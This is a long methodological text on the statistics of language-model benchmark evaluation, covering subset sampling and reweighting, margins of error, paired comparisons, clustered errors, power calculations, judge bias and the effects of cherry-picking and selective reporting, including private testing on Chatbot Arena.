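Each total is the average of the group scores, weighted by the group shares. Model A's total is 0.60 × 95 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.10 × 40 = 85.0 on the whole benchmark and 0.20 × 95 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.50 × 40 = 63.0 on the subset. A leads B by half a point on the whole benchmark but trails it by 11.5 points on the subset, although neither model's accuracy within any group has changed.

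A scores five points higher on easy items and B scores 25 points higher on hard ones, so A leads overall only if easy items outnumber hard items by more than five to one. The ratio in the whole benchmark is six to one, so A leads there. Which model is better therefore depends on the target population. If half the questions in a clinic are hard, the subset is the better guide, even though it misrepresents the benchmark.

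Reweighting recovers the full-set scores from the subset by multiplying each model's accuracy within each group by that group's share of the whole benchmark and adding the results. This gives 85.0 for A and 84.5 for B again. With real samples the result is only an estimate, because the group scores have random error. If the subset has 100 items, its 20 easy items represent 60% of the benchmark, so one wrong answer on an easy item lowers the score by three points, compared with 0.2 for any of the 50 hard items.

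The method requires correct group labels, the groups' true shares and a random choice of items within each group. Suppose the researchers picked the hard items by hand, and A got 60% of those right instead of 40%. Reweighting would then give A a score of 87.0 instead of 85.0, and the data would not reveal the error. When nobody knows how a study selected its items, reweighting by difficulty corrects the mix of difficulty but no other bias.

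An empty group is also a problem. If the subset had no hard items, the easy and medium items would account for 81 points of A's full score and 78 of B's. The hard items, a tenth of the benchmark, could add 0 to 10 points to each. A's full score would lie between 81 and 91 and B's between 78 and 88, so either model could be ahead. The study could narrow the target population to easy and medium items or test some hard ones.

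### Four ways of sampling from BenchHub

BenchHub measured how much the subject mix matters for real models. It ran 15 open-weight models on 32,954 English and 21,541 Korean questions, then simulated 100 tests of 1,000 questions under each of four sampling strategies. The first two were simple random sampling and stratified sampling by subject. The third copied the subject mix of MixEval, a benchmark designed to resemble users' queries, and the fourth copied that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people put their own questions to chatbots and vote on the answers. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MixEval but only 25.5% of Chatbot Arena.

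For each model, the researchers took the gap between its highest and lowest scores under the four strategies. It averaged 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean, and the largest gaps were 4.95 and 7.25 points. (The scores they list for each model give a slightly higher English average, about 3.7.) Four of the English results are typical:

| Model | Random | Stratified | MixEval mix | Chatbot Arena mix |
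|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 73.4% | 70.4% | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.6% | 69.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.4% | 63.8% | 66.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.2% | 60.9% | 63.5% | 63.8% |

Of the 15 models, 14 scored lower on the stratified English sets than on the random ones, probably because the stratified sets contained equal numbers of questions from BenchHub's six broad subjects. Proportional stratified samples should give the same score as simple random samples on average. The unweighted average of Llama-3-70B's six subject scores is 63.8%, the same as its score on the stratified sets, and this calculation comes within 0.2 points of the stratified score for the other three models in the table. A study should state the proportions it used, because a reader who saw only the word "stratified" might expect these scores to match the random ones.

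Qwen3-Next-80B leads under three of the strategies, but Qwen3-30B leads by 1.7 points on the Chatbot Arena mix. Qwen3-30B is much better at technology questions (84.7% to 75.1%) and slightly better at science, while Qwen3-Next-80B is better at the other four subjects. A mix with fewer humanities questions probably has more technology questions, which would favor Qwen3-30B.

The researchers also compared each model's ranks under every pair of strategies, for a total of 90 comparisons in each language. The ranks differed significantly in 53.3% of the English comparisons and 54.4% of the Korean ones. These percentages don't measure the size of the shifts, and with 100 simulated tests per strategy, even a small shift can be significant if it is consistent. In Korean, the top three models by average score were in the same order under all four strategies.

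Changing the mix of questions tends to move most models' scores in the same direction, so it distorts comparisons between studies more than rankings within one. If one study tests Llama-3-70B on a random set and another tests Qwen3-14B on a stratified set, the models' scores differ by 6.5 points. When both models are tested on the same kind of set, the difference is between 1.2 and 3.2 points.

The experiment probably understates the effect of composition, since it varied the subject mix but not difficulty or answer format. The subject labels are also imperfect. The language model that assigned them agreed with the reference labels on 87.1% of validation items. Even the random sets do not represent all of BenchHub, because the researchers first limited each category to 150 questions per answer format.

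### Why a fixed percentage does not carry over

A common shortcut is to copy the sampling percentage from another study. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) recommends sampling at least 30% of the questions in its benchmark, Hydro-SE Bench. The benchmark has 4,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese about water science and engineering. They cover nine subfields and are of three types: basic concepts, engineering applications, and reasoning and calculation.

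Hu and colleagues tested samples from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 points, taking the same percentage of each question type within each subfield. They drew ten samples at each level and used them to score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best and worst of their ten commercial models. Average accuracy changed by less than two points across the levels. Random sampling should produce this result, since sample size affects only how much scores vary from one sample to the next. The error bars spanned no more than five points at 30% and above, but were longer below 30%, especially for calculation questions.

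The formula for the standard error explains the threshold. For a simple random sample of n items from a benchmark of N, on which a model's accuracy is p, the standard error is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − n/N)

The percentage sampled, n/N, affects only the second factor, which is 0.84 for a 30% sample and close to 1 for a very small one. The sampling error therefore depends mostly on the number of items sampled.

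The published scores imply that about 18% of Hydro-SE Bench, or roughly 700 questions, are calculation questions. A 30% sample contains about 210 of them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gets 74.4% of calculation questions right, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points and an error bar five points long. With a 20% sample, the bar would be 6.6 points long. The 30% rule therefore amounts to requiring about 210 questions of the rarest type. For the overall score alone, a 10% sample would meet the same five-point limit, because 400 questions give an error bar of about 4.2 points.

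On benchmarks of other sizes, 30% can be far too little or far too much. For a model that scores 80%, a 30% sample of GPQA Diamond is 59 questions and gives a standard error of 4.4 points, while a 30% sample of MedMCQA is nearly 58,000 questions and gives a standard error of about 0.1 points. A sample of 1,200 questions gives a standard error of 1.0 points on Hydro-SE Bench, where it is 30% of the questions, and 1.2 points on MedMCQA, where it is 0.6%.

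The second factor in the formula also applies only to estimates of the score on the benchmark itself. When the sample size is 100% of the benchmark, all ten of Hu and colleagues' samples are identical and the spread is zero. A study meant to generalize to water engineering as a whole should leave the second factor out, because the benchmark is only a sample of that field.

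## How many questions are needed

The number of questions a study needs depends mainly on the size of the difference it has to detect. A hundred questions are easily enough to distinguish a model that scores 90% from one that scores 60%, but distinguishing 86% from 84% can take thousands. Calculating the number needed starts with the standard error of a single score.

### The margin of error on one score

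Suppose a model can correctly answer a fraction p of the questions in a large frame. A randomly drawn question scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average score is p. The squared distance from that average is (1 − p)² when the answer is right and p² when it is wrong. Weighting these by their probabilities gives the variance, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

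√(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so researchers use the observed score in its place. In about 95% of random samples, the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. That distance is the 95% margin of error, and the score plus or minus the margin is a 95% confidence interval.

At 85% accuracy, the margin is 7.0 points for 100 questions, 3.1 for 500 and 2.0 for the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test split. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) report average margins of 8.3 points on COPA, which has 100 questions, and 0.7 points on MMLU, which has 14,042. They also used the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws questions from the sample, with replacement, and records how much the score varies. With enough redraws, it gave the same margins as the formula.

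The factor √(1 − n/N), which explained the 30% rule for Hydro-SE Bench, is known as the finite population correction. It accounts for the share of the benchmark already tested. For a sample of 500 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA's test split, the factor is 0.78, which reduces the margin of error for the score on the full split from 3.1 points to 2.4. The margin stays at 3.1 points if the sample is used to estimate the score on licensing exam questions in general.

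When two studies use separate questions, their errors are independent and the variances add. With 100 questions each and scores near 85%, the standard error of the difference is √(3.57² + 3.57²), or 5.0 points, and the margin of error is 9.9 points. A gap of less than about ten points between two such studies therefore can't be distinguished from chance. With 66 questions each, the median in Wei and colleagues' review of medical chatbot studies, the margin is about 12 points, even if both teams drew their questions at random.

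### Comparing two models on the same questions

Testing both models on the same questions reduces the error in the difference between their scores, because a hard question tends to lower both. Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions, and A scores 87% and B 83%.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 395 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 45 |

A paired comparison scores each question +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. If only A is right on 40 of 500 questions and only B on 20, the average is (40 − 20)/500, or 4 points. The variance is the share of questions on which the models differ minus the square of the average, 60/500 − 0.04² = 0.1184. The standard error is √(0.1184/500), or 1.54 points, and the 95% margin of error is 3.0 points. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead is 1.0 to 7.0 points.

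An analyst who ignored the pairing would add the two models' variances and get a standard error of 2.25 points and a margin of 4.4. The interval would run from −0.4 to 8.4 points, so B might be the better model. Without shared questions, each model would need to answer about 1,070 to match the paired comparison's precision.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that shows where the gain comes from:

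SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation

The correlation, here 0.54, measures how much the two models tend to get the same questions right. It can't be calculated from the total scores. With the same 87% and 83%, the paired margin could be as low as 1.7 points, if A got every question right that B did, or as high as 4.8, if the models never failed on the same question. Readers can work out the margin only if the study publishes its results for each question. Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap can't replace the paired comparison, because here they overlap (84.1% to 89.9% for A and 79.7% to 86.3% for B) even though the paired comparison puts A clearly ahead.

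McNemar's test uses the same counts but ignores the 440 questions on which the models had the same result. If the models were equally good, each of the other 60 would be as likely to favour A as B. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would then be 1.3%, so the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. A common approximation compares (|40 − 20| − 1)²/60 = 6.02 with a chi-squared distribution, which gives 1.4%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes software that uses the exact calculation when the models differ on fewer than 25 questions and the approximation otherwise. The test gives no interval for the size of the lead, so a study should report the paired margin too.

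When a study does not publish item-level results, the standard error of one model's score can serve as a rough estimate of the paired standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the two were usually close across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. In the example, the paired standard error is 1.54 points, and the standard error of A's score is 1.50. Wang based the rule on tests with right or wrong answers and left out pairs of models whose scores were far apart.

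Testing many pairs of models raises the chance of a false positive. If nine models were equally good, testing all 36 pairs at the 5% level would produce about two false positives on average. Chandrahas compared nine models' published MMLU scores and corrected for this with Holm's method, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. Even with MMLU's 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant.

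The count of three may be too high, as Chandrahas acknowledges. Only total scores were public, so the test had to be unpaired. Each of the three gaps already exceeds two standard errors under the unpaired formula, and a paired test might well have confirmed some or all of them.

### Several questions about one case

Questions about the same case are not independent, so the ordinary formula understates the error. The design effect measures by how much:

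1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per case, and ρ is the correlation between results on questions about the same case. The design effect multiplies the variance, so the margin of error grows by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect. For 100 questions on 20 cases with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. At 85% accuracy, the margin of error rises from 7.0 points to 10.4, about the same as with 45 independent questions.

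Researchers can also estimate the error from the results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when the model did better than its average on both questions or worse on both, and negative when it did better on one and worse on the other. Miller calculated these errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages.

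| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The error on DROP is three times as large as the ordinary formula gives, so its 9,622 questions are only about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H the correction makes little difference. To compare two models, Miller applies the same method to the differences between their scores on each question.

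Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups, because a few groups give little evidence of how much groups vary. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the model's score on the full set of problems only 51% of the time. Bootstrapping by resampling whole templates raised this coverage to only 85%.

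Qiu corrects for this by estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier models' results, and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated samples. The same approach worked on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Tasks from the same project are only weakly correlated (about 0.04), but a test of 40 tasks, 20 from each of two projects, was only as precise as one of 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set. Results from three earlier systems were enough to predict this loss of precision for a typical new system.

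### Several answers to one question

A language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Asking 100 questions ten times each gives 1,000 answers, but less precision than asking 1,000 different questions once. The correct method is to average the ten results for each question and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts:

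(variance between questions + variance between answers/K)/n

The first part of the variance comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from the model answering the same question inconsistently. Only the second falls as K, the number of answers per question, rises. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, which makes the two parts 1/12 and 1/6. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance and takes no more model calls than asking each question twice. New questions are therefore a better use of the budget as long as the benchmark has unused ones.

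Collecting several answers to each question helps more in paired comparisons, because pairing removes much of the variation between questions, and most of the remaining variation comes from the models' inconsistency. Wang gives typical figures for models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 11 points |
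| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging the results of five consecutive saved versions from each run raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

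Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent, but it does not necessarily make the score more precise. At temperature zero, a model would always be right on a true-or-false question it had a 60% chance of answering correctly, and always wrong on one where it had a 40% chance. In Miller's example, where the chances of success run evenly from 0 to 100%, this removes the variance between answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is unchanged. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. If the chances ran evenly from one third to 100%, the average score would rise from 67% to 75%.

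### Setting the number before the test

A study planned around the margin alone will often miss a real difference. If the true gap equals the margin, chance will push the observed gap below it half the time. Power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. That requires the true gap to be 2.8 standard errors, the usual 1.96 plus another 0.84. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is:

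n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B))/δ²

Here δ is the smallest gap worth detecting, and ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' average scores. The σ² terms are each model's variance between answers to the same question, and the K terms are how many answers each model gives per question.

Miller's worked example sets ω² at 1/9 and assumes no variance between answers to the same question. Detecting a three-point gap then takes 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. That is too few if models give one sampled answer per question. With the variance between answers that Miller uses elsewhere, 1/6 for each model, the formula gives about 3,900 questions with one answer per question, or 1,260 with ten.

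These examples assume average scores of about 50%, where the variance is greatest. When each model gives one right or wrong answer per question, the whole bracket in the formula equals the share of questions that only one model gets right, minus δ². The next table assumes scores of about 85% and, for the paired test, that this share is 12%, as it was for A and B.

| True gap | Same questions for both models | Separate questions, per model |
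|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 | 200 |
| 5 points | 370 | 800 |
| 4 points | 580 | 1,250 |
| 3 points | 1,040 | 2,200 |
| 2 points | 2,350 | 5,000 |

The 500-question comparison of A and B had a 74% chance of detecting a true gap of four points, so it was slightly too small. Under the same assumptions, a comparison on the full MedQA test split can detect a gap of about 2.7 points. Researchers can use a pilot or earlier results to estimate the share of questions on which models differ. They should multiply the number of questions by the design effect if the questions come in groups.

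For a benchmark of fixed size, the same formula gives the smallest detectable gap. Under Miller's assumptions, the smallest detectable gap on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, is about 13 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends balancing the number of questions and repeated trials against the budget.

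### Errors that more questions do not reduce

If a language model judges free-text answers and is biased toward a particular model's style, adding questions makes the score more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Three judges scored each comparison with five versions of the prompt, and the target was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt. Ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt.

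In tests of safety and political ideology, Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that also allowed for the choice of judge and prompt. The ordinary standard errors are adequate for a claim about how one named judge, with one prompt, would score similar answers, but they are too small for a claim about which model gives safer answers.

The balance is different when there is an answer key. On MMLU, Messing attributed about 80% of the variance to the questions and only 2.7% to the wording of the prompt, so adding questions was the best first step. The 2.7% figure covers four prompts and excludes a fifth, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies to that prompt were cut off before they reached an answer, and counting them as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

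Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculated that when a single judge gives marks from 0 to 5, even unlimited questions cannot make a difference between two models significant unless it is at least 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points. The calculated limits are probably too high for a careful study, because Anand deliberately included a weak judge among the nine used to derive them. Asking the judge which of two answers was better almost removed the problem, but the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often, so each pair has to be judged in both orders.

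### Small tests and scores near 100%

The ordinary margin of error relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. With few questions, or a score close to 0 or 100%, the curve is lopsided and the approximation fails. For example, a model that gets every question right has an estimated standard error of zero, whether the test had 7 questions or 7,000.

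Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, because the bootstrap can only resample results already observed.

They recommend two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p, so it uses the standard error at each candidate accuracy instead of the one calculated from the observed score. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior in which every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After s correct answers out of n, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval covers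 the middle 95% of it.

| Correct answers | Ordinary interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 100% to 100% | 64.6% to 100% | 63.1% to 99.7% |
| 98 of 100 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% | 96.4% to just under 100% |

Both methods take a line or two of code. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the ordinary interval works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they don't give a minimum number because it depends on the data. The alternatives do no worse on large tests, so a study can use the Wilson interval for any single accuracy.

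For small paired or clustered tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian models that include the pairing or the clusters. These models had the best coverage in their simulations, but the simulations favored them because the data came from the same kind of model that the method assumes. When only the significance of a paired difference matters, McNemar's exact test also avoids the bell-curve approximation.

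### Whether a fixed benchmark needs an error bar

One objection to this is that a benchmark is a fixed list. Nobody drew the MedQA questions at random from all possible medical questions, so by this argument a model's score on the whole list has no sampling error.

That is correct if the claim is only about the questions on the list. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on those questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider population of similar questions generalized accuracy. In its results for GPQA Diamond, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider, and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the work, the ordinary standard error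 is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

Benchmark accuracy still needs an error bar if the model's answers vary between runs, but the bar should cover only that variation. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the aim is to know the answers to those particular questions.

Most researchers want to draw conclusions that extend beyond the questions they tested. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and both always give the same answers. B is certainly better on that list. But Wang points out that the number correct would typically vary by about five from one set of 100 such questions to another, so a two-question lead is little evidence that B would also score higher on another set.

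When a benchmark's questions were not sampled at random, Miller calculates the error bar by assuming they came from a large, unseen population. The standard error then describes how much scores would vary between question sets drawn from that population. It does not account for selection bias, so the true uncertainty about a model's wider ability is probably larger.

The choice of target can change which models a leaderboard appears to separate. The error bars for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. These error bars do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs.

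## Preventing selection after the results are known

The margins of error in the previous section assume that researchers would have published their result whatever it was. If they ran several comparisons and published the one they liked best, the published gap will probably be too large and its margin of error too narrow. Cherry-picking means choosing items, benchmarks or runs because of the result they give.

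There are several ways to select results after seeing them. A team can draw several subsets with different seeds and report only one, or try several benchmarks, prompts or versions of its own model and report only one. It can test in batches and stop as soon as its preferred model is far enough ahead. It can also run the whole test and then leave out the topics on which its preferred model did badly.

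Selecting questions after seeing the results is not always dishonest. Suppose a team notices that its preferred model did badly on the cardiology questions, rereads them, finds several badly worded and drops the topic. The questions may well be bad, but the team would probably not have reread them if the model had done well, and equally bad questions in other topics stay in the test. The effect on the score is the same as if the team had dropped the topic to raise the score.

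*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) uses "cherry-picking" more broadly, for any "deliberate or random" choice of a few datasets that may not be representative. But a random choice made before anyone sees the results causes only random error.

### How much selection can add

Suppose a team compares two equally good models on 20 separate random subsets. Both models answer the same 75 questions in each subset, and exactly one model is right on 12% of them, so the gap between their scores has a standard error of 4 points. If the gaps are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 20 in favour of the model the team favours will average 1.87 standard errors, or about 7.5 points.

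| Subsets tried | Average largest gap in the favoured direction | Chance of at least one significant lead for the favoured model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 5 | 4.7 points | 12% |
| 10 | 6.2 points | 22% |
| 20 | 7.5 points | 40% |
| 50 | 9.0 points | 72% |

Subsets from the same benchmark usually share questions, so their gaps are similar and choosing among them makes less difference. If every two subsets share a fraction f of their questions, the average largest gap is multiplied by √(1 − f). A gap of 7.5 points falls to 5.3 when half the questions are shared and to 2.4 when 90% are. Random subsets of 75 questions from the 198 in GPQA Diamond share about 38% on average, which reduces the gap to 5.9 points. Subsets of the same size from the MedQA test split share about 6%, which reduces it to 7.2.

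Stopping early has a similar effect. If a team checks for significance after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant gap, its chance of a false positive in either direction rises from 5% to about 19%.

Dropping topics requires only one run. Suppose a test has ten topics of equal size, and the gap between two equally good models again has a standard error of 4 points. Leaving out the topic where the favoured model does worst relative to the other adds 2.2 points to its lead on average, and leaving out the two worst adds 4.0.

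Choosing individual questions can change the comparison much more. In the earlier example with 500 questions, model A led by four points, but there were 20 questions that only model B answered correctly. Someone who had seen the results could combine those 20 with 80 questions on which both models were right or both were wrong. On that subset of 100, B would lead by 20 points.

Choosing among runs can also raise a score considerably. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, a random attempt scored 25.8 points on average, while the best of eight attempts scored 38.0. Picking the attempt that did best on a separate set of development cases gave 32.2. That gain of 6.4 points is genuine because the choice didn't use the hidden cases that determined the final score. A user could get the same benefit by running the model eight times and choosing the same way. Getting the other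 5.8 points requires seeing the final scores before choosing.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Readers rarely learn how many results a developer left out, but outsiders could detect some of the hidden tests on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of the site's head-to-head votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 of the site's contests between January and March 2025 to identify unreleased models competing anonymously.

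"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested ten. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that read images. Developers could test many variants and publish only the best one's score. Chatbot Arena calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. The method assumes an unbiased sample of results, and publishing only the best of several scores violates that assumption.

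How much a developer gains is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1,200. In their main text, the best of 20 variants scores about 50 points above the average, but a summary box gives about 100 points for only ten. These figures are inconsistent, since trying more variants should raise the maximum. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own analysis gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

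Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, entering two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are no evidence of a difference. But this does not answer the objection, because the gap between identical copies had to be chance, and a developer who may publish the higher score benefits from that chance. With margins of about 21 points, as in this test, the higher-scoring of two identical copies would score six points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 21 points too high.

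LMArena argues more convincingly that votes cast after a model's release reduce the bias. The selection doesn't affect those votes, so the bias halves once a model has as many new votes as old ones, and it eventually disappears. LMArena also promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, so a developer could test exactly ten and avoid the label.

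Some of the gain from private testing is legitimate. Two different versions of a larger Aya Vision model scored 1,059 and 1,097. If the second really is better, releasing it is good product development. Only the part of its lead that would disappear in a new test is bias.

The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer can test models privately, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Equal access would make the competition fairer, but developers with more variants to test would still gain more.

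### Choosing the benchmark

Choosing among random subsets after seeing the results exploits chance, so the gain in score shrinks as the subsets get larger. Choosing among benchmarks also exploits real differences in what models are good at, and adding questions to each benchmark doesn't remove those differences.

In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues showed that the choice of tasks can change which model ranks first. They took the scores of 55 language models, now old, on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, and recalculated the ranking for every combination of tasks. Six different models came first in at least one of the 70 combinations of four tasks, and almost 60 of those combinations gave different top threes.

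Leaving out a single task can change which model ranks first. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score did fairly well on all five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list, but did not come first on any of them. Leaving out one task could put either of two other models on top. The ranking of more recent models also depends on which questions are used. For example, Qwen3-30B overtook Qwen3-Next-80B on BenchHub's imitation of the Chatbot Arena question mix.

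Researchers have more room to choose in fields without a standard benchmark. Dehghani and colleagues describe studies of recommender systems, which suggest films or products, where the same methods ranked in a different order when researchers changed the measure of success. They also say that researchers sometimes leave out failed experiments to avoid bad reviews, and call this "rigging the lottery".

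### Evidence of selective reporting

*GardenBench* (2026) points out that developers can publish results only for the benchmarks on which their models do well. Measuring how often they do this is difficult because it requires the unpublished results.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used Epoch AI's collection of scores to test indirectly whether developers train for particular benchmarks or report scores selectively. It estimated each model's general ability twice, once from nine benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading developers had published a score, and once from ten on which none had. Either practice should make the developers' models look better on the first group. The models did look better there, but only by an amount equal to two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37.

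This is weak evidence against selective reporting. Nineteen benchmarks are too few to detect a modest effect, and some of the scores come from Epoch AI's own runs, which developers cannot withhold. The test is therefore better at detecting training for particular benchmarks.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes more direct evidence of unfair comparisons. Chandak and colleagues checked seven papers that claimed to have improved models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. They found that papers had understated how well the models did before the training, which made the improvement look larger. Choosing a poor prompt for the baseline model can lower its score, even when both models answer the same questions.

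In medicine, many results never appear. Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025), in *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, looked for results from 316 studies that a US registry listed as completed before 2021. Only 65 (20.6%) had disclosed results within three years, in the registry or in a journal. The rate was higher for randomised trials (27 of 74).

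The true disclosure rate is probably higher, because the search relied largely on articles that gave the study's registration number. All these studies also predate ChatGPT. Because nobody has seen the missing results, we cannot tell from these figures whether disappointing ones were more likely to go unpublished.

*A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, a paper on diagnosing appendicitis in children, cites a review of cancer prediction models in which the reporting did not match the results in about a quarter of studies. The paper infers that selective reporting "almost certainly" affects appendicitis research too, which is plausible, although nobody has measured it there.

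### Registering the plan in advance

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. For a benchmark study, the plan should list the items, models, prompts, grading rules, exclusions and main comparison. Preregistration works in a clinical trial because the data do not exist yet. But with a language model, a team can run the test privately, find a version whose results it likes and then register that version as its plan.

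Researchers who use language models to label data can keep changing the prompt until a false finding appears. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that they register the whole procedure and then run it on the first suitable model released after registration.

Researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models in two tasks where they knew the true answer. One task was to spot AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed. The other was to pick which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories, where the second day should be the answer half the time. A result counted as a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. Of the 23 false findings in the first task, 17 did not recur with the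 next model. In the second task, 32 of 44 did not recur.

The second result shows that most of these findings were due to chance. Across the whole experiment, about a quarter of all combinations of model and settings passed the 53% threshold. Of the settings that passed with one model, 27% passed again with the next, so searching for good settings in advance gave a researcher almost no advantage. The remaining false findings are largely due to the low threshold, since an ordinary significance test on 100 items would require 59%.

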